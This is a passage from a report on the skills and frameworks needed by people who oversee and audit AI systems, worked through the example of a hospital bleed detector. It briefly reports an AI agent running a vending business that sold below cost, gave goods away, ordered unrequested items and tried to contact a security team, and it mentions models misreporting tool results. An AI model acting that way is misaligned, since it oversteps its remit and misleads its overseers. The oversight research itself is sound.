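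Network Intelligence's *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, a blog post by a security firm, quotes some of the draft statements from June 2025, which NIST may have reworded before publication. They include "Knowledge of data poisoning cyberattacks", which are attempts to corrupt a system through its training data, and "Skill in measuring non-explainable risk". The second follows the grammar, but it is hard to think what a person would do to demonstrate it. The most relevant to overseers is "Skill in identifying possible mistakes or hallucinations in AI-generated outputs", where hallucinations are plausible inventions. A radiologist should certainly have this skill, but the statement covers different tasks because it leaves out what makes each one difficult. She could be excellent at spotting an invented reference in a chatbot's summary and poor at spotting a bleed that a detector has missed.

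The AI area contains 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. It leans much more heavily on knowledge than the framework as a whole, which had 662 knowledge statements and 540 skill statements in the same release. One likely reason is that writers can get knowledge statements from documents, while skill statements depend on someone having seen the work done.

The main omission for oversight is that a competency area contains no tasks, so it cannot specify who should check an output, when to override it or when to stop the system. NIST intended to add AI to its work roles separately, and its plans covered strategy, the security of AI systems and the use of AI in security work. Those priorities make sense for a cybersecurity framework, but a hospital would still have to write the radiologist's oversight tasks itself.

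The US defence department's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* work role is closer to the safety officer's job. Its skills include identifying "risk over the lifespan of an AI solution" and assessing AI for bias. An employer would still need to specify which risks to identify, in which system, and what the specialist may do about them.

### The nuclear operator catalogues

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this method extensively to the control rooms of nuclear power plants. It licenses reactor operators individually, so it needs exams it can defend, and it publishes catalogues of what operators must know and be able to do. The catalogues still use the word "abilities", which the NICE Framework has merged into skills.

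Each catalogue covers a particular kind of plant. *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (Tindell and Cushing, 2020) covers pressurised water reactors, in which the water that cools the core stays under pressure and heats a separate steam circuit. Tindell and Cushing also prepared a catalogue for boiling water reactors, where the cooling water itself turns to steam. The NRC's 2021 catalogue of the same title covers only the Westinghouse AP1000, even though the AP1000 is also a pressurised water reactor.

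The entries are therefore narrow. One item in the AP1000 catalogue, rated 3.1 for importance on a five-point scale, concerns the letdown heat exchanger, which cools water drawn off from the reactor's coolant for cleaning. No exam could cover a whole catalogue, so these ratings help examiners choose which items to test. Examiners and plant owners use the catalogues and the NRC's examination standards to write exams that sample the topics listed in federal regulations. An earlier edition, the NRC's *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (2007), describes the aim as "content-valid" exams, whose questions represent what the job requires.

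An equivalent for the hospital would name the particular detector, list its known weaknesses, rate the importance of each, and supply questions for an exam that radiologists must pass before using it. A radiologist who moved to a hospital with another vendor's detector would take a different exam. Writing these catalogues would be difficult for hospitals because of the amount of work involved. There are few reactor designs and they change slowly, so the NRC can spend years on a catalogue and use it for many more. A hospital may run many imaging tools, and each can change with a software update. Hospitals will probably have to reuse most of a catalogue for similar tools and write only the section on failure modes separately for each one.

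### Deriving the requirements for the head-scan tool

The table applies the method to one task for each of the hospital's overseers. It follows the NICE grammar, and "guess" marks places where an analyst would have to choose something plausible without enough evidence.

| | Radiologist | Clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compare the detector's output with the head scan and accept or override it | Compare the detector's output with radiologists' reports each week and escalate unexplained changes |
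| Knowledge | Knowledge of structures and artefacts that resemble fresh blood on CT | Knowledge of changes to scanners, software and scan labels that can affect the detector |
| Knowledge | Knowledge of the kinds of scan on which this detector does badly (guess) | Knowledge of how often the detector and the reports normally disagree at this hospital (guess) |
| Skill | Skill in distinguishing calcium from fresh blood on a flagged scan | Skill in distinguishing chance variation from a real change on a control chart |
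| Skill | Skill in finding unflagged bleeds at night-shift reading speed (guess) | Skill in presenting a case for suspending the detector to a committee (guess) |
| Observable test | Read 60 archived scans, among them 10 unflagged bleeds, 10 correct alarms and 10 false alarms; find at least 9 of the unflagged bleeds and dismiss at least 8 of the false alarms (guess) | Review a year of weekly figures in which the examiner has planted one fault; report it within three weeks of its start and recommend an action (guess) |

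Some of these entries have good support. Radiologists in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues blamed false alarms on calcium and image artefacts. A changed scan label stopped an algorithm from running at the Mayo Clinic.

Most of the guesses about the radiologist concern this detector and her working conditions. The analyst can take the list of difficult scans from the vendor's manual, but the vendor may not have tested every kind of scan that the hospital produces. Reading speed at night is a guess until somebody measures it. The pass marks are also guesses, because they depend on how many missed bleeds the hospital will accept. The mix of scans is artificial because the analyst has to trade realism against the radiologist's time. At the rate for trauma patients, 60 scans would contain about one unflagged bleed, and a test with 10 unflagged bleeds would need nearly 670 scans.

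A small change in wording would make the safety officer's task almost useless. An analyst might well have written "Review the detector's weekly alert count", since the software already produces that figure. If the hospital scans 250 trauma patients a week, the detector would raise about 43 alerts at the rates used earlier, and chance alone would typically move that total by about six in either direction. If the share of bleeds that the detector misses doubled from about 10% to 20%, the weekly count would fall by fewer than four. The safety officer would need roughly 25 weeks of figures to distinguish that fall clearly from chance.

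Comparing the output with the radiologists' reports works much better. The number of bleeds that appear in the reports but not among the alerts would rise from about 3.6 to 7.3 a week. The change would be noticeable in about three weeks, which is the basis for the limit in the test. This works only if the radiologists do not start deferring to the detector.

The analyst is guessing at the safety officer's second skill because it depends on who at the hospital has the authority to suspend the detector, which the analyst may not know.

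### What the method needs

A job analysis works best when there are experienced job holders to interview, the tasks change little, and past failures are on record. The NRC has all three for older reactors. The AP1000 was harder because its catalogue came out in 2021, before the first American AP1000 began commercial operation in 2023. But the NRC could still draw on decades of experience with other pressurised water reactors.

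The hospital can more easily find experts to describe the radiologist's skills than the safety officer's. Radiologists were reading head scans long before anyone sold a bleeding detector, so plenty of them can explain what calcium looks like. Far fewer have used this detector long enough to learn how it usually behaves, and when it is new, nobody at the hospital has. The safety officer's role may not have existed before. An analyst can draw on published lists, such as Health Education England's, which includes familiarity with clinical audit and risk management for AI software. The analyst can also consult people in similar jobs, such as staff who monitor the accuracy of laboratory tests, but those staff cannot describe a failure that only this kind of tool produces.

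Tasks are also less stable than in a control room. NIST's webinar *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) includes a survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity staff, in which 65% of respondents said that over the past year AI had increased the time they spent deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations. Frequency ratings from a year earlier would have been wrong for most of them. In the same webinar, Blair Taylor of Towson University described how a group of educators, officials and employers had six months to write a curriculum on AI and cybersecurity, work that can take years to mature. She said one of the main difficulties was that AI was changing faster than they could develop the material. The group revised its draft using comments from government experts and results from pilot schools, which seems a reasonable way to handle a subject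 that keeps changing.

The record of failures is often the weakest input for a new AI role, because hospitals that do not monitor their tools do not build one. It is also the easiest input to create. Before switching the detector on, the hospital can run it on old scans from patients whose diagnoses it already knows. At the rates used above, the detector would miss about 70 bleeds in 5,000 archived scans of trauma patients. The analyst could sort the missed bleeds by type of scan to replace the guess about the detector's weaknesses, and show them to radiologists in interviews to ask how they would have caught them.

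## What published skill frameworks contain

An employer can avoid much of this work by adopting an existing framework. Several now cover AI. Some are for staff who use AI in their own jobs, as the radiologist does. Others are for specialists in assurance, such as auditors, who measure and report whether an AI system can be trusted.

### Frameworks for people who use AI

The *AI Skills Framework* is for professionals in any field. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, developed it through applied research, expert review and trials with partner organisations. The framework distinguishes people who use AI, people who integrate it into an organisation, people who build it, and people who "frame" it by setting rules and shaping public debate. The radiologist clearly uses AI, but the safety officer is harder to place because monitoring an installed tool is partly integration and partly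 governance, which the institute counts as framing.

The framework consists of "skill components", abilities a person can demonstrate, such as "Demonstrating compliance with high-risk AI requirements". Each component has five levels: no familiarity, awareness, use in familiar settings, flexible use, and mastery, which includes guiding others. Employers can sort the components by subject, job or AI system. Sorting by system looks the most useful for oversight because it could group all the skills a person needs to oversee one system, such as a bleeding detector.

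The levels are less useful because they describe how independently someone works rather than how many mistakes they make, so the hospital would still have to set its own limit on missed bleeds.

*Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023) comes closer to the radiologist's work. Russell, Lovett Novak and colleagues interviewed 15 experts, drafted competencies from the transcripts and asked the experts to comment on the drafts. The result has 25 subcompetencies under six headings, one of which covers evaluating a tool's accuracy, safety, biases and suitability for the setting. The radiologist would need those skills to ask whether a detector tested on routine scans will work on trauma patients. Because the competencies are meant for all health professionals and any AI tool, they don't mention calcium deposits or blurred scans, and a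 hospital would have to add those.

### Frameworks for assurance and audit

SFIA, the Skills Framework for the Information Age, is an international framework for digital jobs. Its guidance on AI assurance assigns professional skills, such as audit, risk management and machine learning, to four typical roles. Engineers and operations staff build and run AI systems, governance staff set the controls and judge the risks, change staff adapt jobs and training, and independent auditors give an opinion on whether the controls work. The guidance requires these roles to be kept separate. An auditor who had helped design the hospital's monitoring of the detector, for example, would be assessing her own work.

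SFIA also has seven levels of responsibility, so two people with a similar skill can be responsible for different things. In its example, an engineer at level 4 sets up monitoring for a model, a governance lead at level 5 makes sure such monitoring is mandatory, and a board member at level 7 decides how much risk the organisation will accept. The hospital could use these levels to specify whether its safety officer only monitors the detector or also decides which tools must be monitored.

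The guidance separates skills from "literacy", the background knowledge that each role needs. Auditors, for example, need to understand "realistic AI failure modes and systemic risk patterns". Each role has three such short statements, and the employer has to work out which failure modes are realistic for its own system. None of the four roles fits the radiologist, who uses the software's output to make decisions about patients. The people who operate AI in SFIA's scheme keep the software running.

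ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Its syllabus covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques, with operations carrying the most weight in the exam. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, so the certificate suits audit firms whose staff need to learn about AI but excludes data scientists who want to learn auditing.

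ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) applies to organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company or hospital uses to control its AI. It requires these organisations to define the competence their auditors need and check that the auditors have it. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which lets technical experts fill gaps in an audit team's knowledge under an auditor's direction. A certificate would show that the hospital has a procedure for choosing who oversees the detector, but not that the people chosen can find a bleed.

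| | appliedAI Institute | Clinician competencies | SFIA AI guidance | ISACA AI audit certificate | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and how | A non-profit, through research, expert review and trials with partners | Academics, through 15 expert interviews and feedback on drafts | The SFIA body, by mapping its skills to four roles | A professional association | International committees, by consensus |
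| Whom it covers | Professionals in any field | Health professionals | Engineers, governance staff, change staff, auditors | Qualified auditors | Bodies that certify AI management systems, and their auditors |
| Main headings | Using, integrating, building, framing | AI basics; ethics; clinical encounters; evaluation; workflow; learning from practice | Skills, literacy, levels of responsibility | Governance and risk; operations; audit tools and techniques | Requirements for the body, its staff and its audits |
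| Level of detail | Individual skills, each at five levels | 25 subcompetencies | Named skills, and three knowledge statements per role | Exam topics | Requirements for an organisation |
| How competence is assessed | Placement on a level | No set test | No set test | Written exam | The body evaluates its own auditors |
| When it is revised | No schedule in the overview | One-off study | No schedule in the guidance | Holders must complete further training every year | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |

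### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) deals with a market that grew before anyone had agreed what its workers should know. AI assurance employed an estimated 12,500 people in the UK, and firms reported difficulty finding staff with the full range of skills. Their customers could not easily tell who was good. The quality of existing certificates was hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

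The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute to find out what AI auditors need. They concluded that every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, law and ethics, and the sector in which the system operates. Auditors who examine an organisation's governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. All must be able to evaluate a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. Some existing schemes, including the AI governance certificate from the IAPP, a privacy association, may teach part of what is needed, but newcomers had no clear way into the job.

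The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals. It argued that best practice for AI audits is still emerging, so certifying a process might suggest a consensus that does not exist and make methods harder to update. General requirements for firms would be difficult to write because their services vary so much.

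The first of these arguments also counts against certifying individuals, because examiners need some consensus about which answers are correct. The government partly accepts this. It thought a regulated profession was premature and put a skills framework and a code of ethics first, with certification or registration to follow. It suggested starting with auditing, since that part of the market is relatively mature.

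In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to do this work, led by BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, for an initial period of one year. BCS lists five workstreams and what each must deliver in that year:

- a skills and competencies framework, which takes account of existing ones in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it;
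- requirements on the information that auditors need from the firms they examine;
- recommendations on data standards and on matching the framework to those of other countries;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether it should certify its members or register them.

The eight founding members include the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement; the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI; and two independent experts. They are well placed to write a framework that certification bodies can use. None is a hospital or another organisation that mainly deploys AI in its own services, so the consortium will depend on its observers and industry advisory group to learn what an audit is like for deployers.

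There was still no agreed framework by the autumn. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting on 28 September, includes a session to test the "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience. techUK, the trade association that leads the advisory group, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's structural problems.

### Accrediting auditors of frontier AI

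Auditors of the most capable general-purpose systems need rarer skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for people who audit the companies that build these systems. Its foundation tier would establish basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, evaluating a system's capabilities, or alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended). This would make it clear that an auditor endorsed only in cybersecurity has not demonstrated specialist competence in biological risks.

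Organisations could also gain accreditation, based on their credentialed staff and quality management, and governments might require it before buying AI services. People without accreditation could still take part in audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues want to recruit academic researchers for these roles, since many already have the technical skills and would need only extra training. The programme would also need a way to punish bad work. For this, Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

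The endorsements would be much easier to design in some fields than in others. Information security already has an established market of testers, and an examiner can check whether a candidate finds a planted security hole. For frontier AI audits in general, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written criteria that are both detailed enough and widely accepted. In alignment, it is much less clear what a candidate should have to do to earn an endorsement, so the first ones may certify familiarity with current research more than an ability to find problems.

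### Who the auditors are

Accreditation helps readers of an audit only if they can tell who carried it out. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work with each other, with their surroundings and with other AI systems. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents of their own, bringing the total to 4,259. Software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. Three reviewers screened the remaining titles and abstracts, and two matching votes decided whether a document was read in full. The final set contained 58 documents.

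Of the 58 documents, 26 (44.8%) referred directly to an "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, and end-users in 39.7%. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification.

These figures need careful interpretation because about two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one, and people proposing an approach can decide on staffing later. Davis and colleagues also excluded ISO and IEEE standards, which are among the most likely places to find requirements for auditors. The review therefore describes what researchers and companies had written about one kind of audit by late 2024. Most of them evidently did not think to specify an auditor's qualifications.

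Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that audit reports include information about the auditors. This is one of the six features of an audit card, a structured summary of an evaluation's context. It covers the auditors' expertise, such as relevant knowledge and accreditations, and their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. To protect privacy, a report can give the background anonymously and for the team as a whole.

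Staufer and colleagues examined 25 earlier works on AI evaluation, 13 of which made the auditor's identity a central argument, according to the scores in the summary table. They also examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025. Twelve of these reports gave some details of the auditors' expertise, but only three described the auditors' background.

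An audit card would not show whether the auditors were competent. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully a report disclosed its context, so an audit with no review process could still earn full marks on review if its report disclosed and justified this. Disclosure is still useful because it can reveal missing expertise. If a report on the bleeding detector lists two statisticians and no radiologist, the hospital knows to ask who judged whether the missed bleeds were dangerous.

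Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, examine how missing expertise affects the result of a robustness audit. Such an audit assesses whether a system still behaves acceptably when conditions change, for instance when scans are blurred. They derived 43 audit requirements from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, and then asked practitioners to rate the requirements.

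Two of the requirements concern skills. The first is that an audit team should combine the kinds of expertise the system calls for, which may include machine learning, security, law, auditing and knowledge of the field. If the team lacks one of them, it should state how this limits the audit's conclusions. The second is that people should receive training suited to their roles, updated periodically as methods, attacks and laws change. Eighteen of the 74 studies supported the first requirement, and eight supported the second.

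Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people to rate the requirements and kept the answers of 128 practitioners, who were probably more interested in the subject than the others. Across all the requirements, 81.2% of their ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". This shows that the requirements seem sensible to people in the field, but, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more problems. The practitioners' written comments may have been more valuable than their ratings. Two respondents noticed that the list neglected components supplied by other companies, and this became a 44th requirement.

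### Where the frameworks agree, differ and fall silent

Nearly all of these frameworks and proposals call for both technical knowledge and knowledge of rules and risks, and most let the balance vary by role. Few people now think a general course on AI prepares someone to audit it.

The frameworks disagree more about what makes an assessor trustworthy. SFIA treats separating auditors from engineers as essential, but in nearly half of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, the system's own developers took part, often because nobody else had the access or the knowledge. The vendor's engineer may know better than anyone why the detector fails on blurred scans, but she also has the strongest reason to play the failure down. As a compromise for frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company under audit but let other team members hold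 shares if they disclose them. A hospital could similarly have the engineer answer questions and someone else write the conclusions.

The frameworks also differ in whose competence they cover. The appliedAI Institute and ISACA assess a person, ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for an organisation, and audit cards describe the people behind a single report. Competence at one level does not guarantee competence at another. For example, an accredited body can send an inexperienced team.

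Most of the frameworks don't specify when a person should intervene. Under SFIA, engineers should be aware of "escalation thresholds", the points at which they must report a problem to someone senior, but each organisation has to set its own. Owotogbe and colleagues come closest to specifying when to intervene. Their requirements leave the numbers to each organisation, but an audit should state when a person must review a result and whether the reviewer may correct it, reject it, approve continued use or stop the system.

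For the bleeding detector, the hospital could derive such a number from the rates used earlier. With 250 trauma scans a week, radiologists would normally report about 11 unflagged bleeds in three weeks. Suppose the safety officer must alert the committee when radiologists report 18 or more in that time. Chance alone would trigger this rule in about 3% of three-week periods. If the share of missed bleeds doubled, the rule would detect the change in about 80% of three-week periods. Any of these frameworks could include knowing that thresholds matter as a competency, but the safety officer also needs this particular threshold, and somebody at the hospital has to choose it by weighing false alarms against delay.

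The frameworks give little help with missing expertise either. An audit team can hire a specialist or disclose the gap, but an overseer in the middle of a shift can do neither. If the only radiologist on duty has never used the detector, the hospital needs a rule for that shift, such as switching off the detector's alerts or having a trained colleague check her reports by video link.

### When a team holds the skills

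The skills on these long lists could be divided among several people. A radiologist, a data scientist and a lawyer together know far more about the bleeding detector than any one of them could learn. Much of the field already works this way. Nearly two-thirds of the documents in the review by Davis and colleagues describe joint audits, with three roles on average. In one of them, on AI tools in radiology, a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case in which the AI failed.

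That arrangement works because both people look at the same scans at the same time. The data scientist can see that the failures come from one scanner, and the radiologist can see that they are all thin bleeds next to bone. Working alone, either might have dismissed the pattern. If they write separate reports, a manager who understands neither may file them without connecting the two findings.

The benefit therefore depends on whether team members repeat the same task or each do part of it. Suppose two radiologists check the same scans independently, and each finds 90% of the bleeds that the detector missed. Together they would find 99%, since a bleed is missed only if both overlook it. Real teams will do worse than this, because two radiologists tend to overlook the same difficult scans. But suppose a data scientist has a 90% chance of spotting a decline in the detector's performance, and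 a radiologist has a 90% chance of recognising the cause once the data scientist tells her about it. The team then has only an 81% chance of both spotting and explaining the decline, and every further handover lowers it.

Specialists who work in a team need skills they could do without if they worked alone. They have to recognise when a problem belongs to someone else's field, which takes some knowledge of that field. For example, a data scientist should know that a missed bleed in a patient on blood thinners may be urgent, even if she cannot read a head scan. Specialists also have to explain their findings to people who cannot check them, and say how sure they are. The appliedAI Institute regards collaboration and communication as essential but does not list them as separate AI skills. An employer who assesses only the listed skills could therefore assemble a team of excellent specialists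 who cannot work together.

Brundage and colleagues warn that accountability may become diluted when several organisations share an audit, as it could have between the two overseers of the hiring system. They propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report, including subcontractors' work. The lead auditor has to decide how far to rely on a biosecurity expert whose reasoning she may be unable to follow, and to notice if the cybersecurity team and the AI team have each assumed that the other would check for tampered training data. She could also become a figurehead who signs what a subcontractor has written. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring her to sign the findings personally, a rule that improved results in financial auditing.

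A team is most useful when there is time to consult it. An audit takes weeks, and the safety officer can usually wait until morning to ask a data scientist about an odd chart. The radiologist reading a trauma scan at four in the morning has perhaps a few minutes, and her colleagues are asleep. To benefit from their knowledge, she must recognise the scans on which neither she nor the detector is reliable, and the hospital must make sure that somebody answers when she calls.

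## Why a list of skills leaves things out

A hospital could combine all of these frameworks, add its own job analysis and still have an incomplete list. No one will know about some of the tool's failures when the analyst writes the list, and experts cannot put everything they know into words. The work also differs from one hospital to the next, and some of what makes oversight effective isn't a skill. These gaps need different remedies, and a longer list does not help where no person can do the task.

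### Failures that nobody has seen yet

An analyst can list the skill needed to catch a failure only if someone knows the failure can happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this knowledge will always be incomplete for AI agents. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. More testing would reveal some of the unknown failures, but testing behaviour over many steps costs much more than testing single answers, and Mitchell and colleagues think most deployers could not afford reliable coverage.

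*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. An analyst listing skills for the agent's overseer would probably have included checking prices, and the agent did sell novelty metal cubes below cost. But it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone pointed out that it was a computer program. An analyst would have been very unlikely to list the skill of spotting such behaviour. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

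The list is bound to be incomplete only if new kinds of failure keep appearing, as well as new examples of old ones. Driving instructors can't list every possible road accident, but they can teach learners to watch for a few common kinds. An overseer could similarly learn to watch for customers who talk the agent into bad deals, without knowing what they will ask for. Agents do give some reason to expect new kinds of failure. Once developers let language models (AI systems that generate text) use software tools, the models could invent a tool that did not exist, use a real one with the wrong settings or misreport its results.

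The bleeding detector does a much narrower job. It can miss a bleed, flag one that isn't there or fail to run, so the kinds of failure are easy to list, but their causes are harder to list. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm stopped running because a scan label had changed, and few people there would have listed that as a possible cause beforehand.

Even a list of known failures may cover only a small share of a system's errors. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined several language models' answers to 4,900 school maths problems, labelled by the skill each required. They looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time, leaving out one type with no correct answers. GPT-4o had one such type, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6%.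 Both models are now dated, but such lists may well cover even less as systems improve, because a better model has fewer obvious weak spots to list.

An employer might reply that overseers don't need a complete list of skills if they can diagnose unfamiliar faults. A good mechanic can find a fault she has never seen by working out what the engine should be doing and checking where it stops doing it. Whether overseers can do the same depends on whether people who have learned to catch some of an AI system's failures can also catch others.

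*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment suggesting that people who know an automated aid can fail may still miss its failures. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid first missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had experienced misses in training, 18.2% failed to catch the fault in time, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning.

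This experience did not help when the aid reported a fault but diagnosed it wrongly. In that case, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and both groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not seem to watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

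The study had usable data from only 23 participants, all new to the simulation. Still, both failures came from the same aid, so the students had to generalise less than an overseer who meets a new fault in a new system. Practice with bleeds the tool missed might do little to make the radiologist question the marks it does make.

More varied practice seems to help, within limits. Airline pilots who practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator, in a varied and unannounced order, later coped better with a surprise combination of the two than pilots who had known what was coming. They showed no clear advantage when the surprise was a faulty speed indicator. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That may be slightly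 too pessimistic, since practice with missed alarms did help the students catch the next one.

A framework can therefore list general diagnostic skill, but an employer should expect that skill to work mainly on faults that resemble those the overseer has practised. For other faults, the hospital could tell the radiologist to stop relying on the tool for a scan, and to report the problem, whenever it does something she cannot explain. Noticing that something is odd is easier than diagnosing it. This rule will not help with every failure, though, because a scan with a bleed the tool missed can look just like the other scans it did not flag.

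### What experts cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually cannot explain how. If a radiologist recognises some bad scans in the same way, before she can say what is wrong with them, part of her expertise is tacit. An analyst who records only what people put into words will leave that part out.

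In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders make decisions, describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. Something felt wrong to him, and he ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein argues that experienced commanders recognise a familiar kind of situation, which tells them what to expect and what to do, and that they become uneasy when events do not match those expectations.

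Tacit knowledge can be uncovered, however. Klein questioned the lieutenant and learned that the water had little effect on the fire and that the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. Cognitive task analysis can recover such cues from other experts too, but the cues are of limited use to beginners. To recognize that a room is hotter than it should be, a person must already know how hot a small kitchen fire makes the next room.

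Skills that experts cannot explain are a bigger problem for trainers than for the people who write lists and exams. A hospital can list "skill in finding unflagged bleeds" and test it on archived scans, even if its best radiologists cannot explain how they find them. However well the skill is described, a trainer will still need to show trainees many scans and tell them each time whether they were right.

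People may also have little tacit expertise about AI systems for an analyst to recover. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for studying errors of judgment, agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Radiologists have had plenty of practice and feedback with head scans, even though they do not learn the outcome of every case, but they have had little of either with a detector that the hospital installed last month.

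Until they do, they may apply intuitions from elsewhere that can mislead them. Stringham and colleagues note that people who have seen a language model write poems understandably assume that it can do simple arithmetic. Mitchell and colleagues review research in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate, and experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. It would often be reasonable to rely on these signs with a human colleague. An analyst who interviewed those programmers could accurately record their habits in a list of skills that makes other overseers worse at overseeing AI.

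The hospital can name and test the radiologist's skill in reading scans without fully describing it, so tacit knowledge seems a less serious obstacle there than it first appears. But for her skill in judging the detector, the analyst first has to find out whether anyone is good at it.

### The same tool in another hospital

Published frameworks describe jobs in general terms, but what an overseer should check also depends on the patients, the staff and when the tool's output arrives. The skills that matter most in one hospital may matter less in another that uses the same software.

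Suppose a trauma centre and a general hospital buy the same detector, and it has the error rates given earlier at both. Of the patients scanned, 14.4% have a bleed at the trauma centre and 5% at the general hospital.

| | Trauma centre | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 75% | About 50% |
| Scans without an alarm that contain a bleed | About 1 in 57 | About 1 in 180 |

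A radiologist at the trauma centre mainly has to keep searching the scans that raised no alarm. At the general hospital, she also has to dismiss a false alarm about as often as she confirms a correct one, without starting to ignore all alarms. If she moves to the trauma centre and keeps her habit of doubting alarms, she will be wrong more often. The real differences are probably larger, because the hospitals may use different scanners and treat different kinds of patients, which could change the error rates. These figures show that the work differs between the hospitals, but not how well radiologists cope with the change.

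The skills a radiologist needs also depend on the workflow. If the tool's marks appear as soon as she opens a scan, they can influence her judgment before she has formed her own view, an effect known as anchoring. She then needs the discipline to read the images independently. Another hospital could have the software hide the marks until radiologists have recorded their first impressions, a measure that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Radiologists there would depend less on self-discipline.

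In the head-scan case of Gaube and colleagues, emergency clinicians may also act on the tool's output. If they decide on treatment before a radiologist has read the scan, they need to know how much to trust an alarm. If the hospital leaves the sorting of scans almost entirely to the software, someone has to check how long the scans at the bottom of the reading list wait, because a scan with a bleed that the software missed will also be read later.

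Framework writers can keep the general statement and let each employer fill in the details. "Knowledge of how common bleeds are among local patients" applies in both hospitals, even though the rate differs. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting those details, including the system's known limitations, the staff's abilities and the rules they work under. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found that completing it in depth requires people who know the work, people who know the technology and people who know AI governance and ethics.

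This gap is the easiest to close because much of the missing information already exists in the hospital and someone only has to collect it, though a small hospital may not employ everyone needed to do so. A radiologist certified elsewhere will also have to learn how often the detector raises false alarms at her new hospital, and who acts on them before she does.

### What the overseer cannot supply alone

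An overseer could have every skill on a complete list and still be ineffective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes the four-part test mentioned earlier and derives it from what a person needs to avert a risk reliably. The four conditions are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies them to the radiologist.

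| Condition | What it means | What training can add | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Practice in using the controls quickly | A working override, permission to use it, and time to act before the output takes effect |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and her options | Knowledge of the tool's limits; practice with its errors | Output she can interpret, the patient's earlier scans, and enough time to look |
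| Self-control | She can decide on any available action and carry it out | The ability to notice when her attention is slipping | Enough sleep between shifts, and work varied enough to hold her attention |
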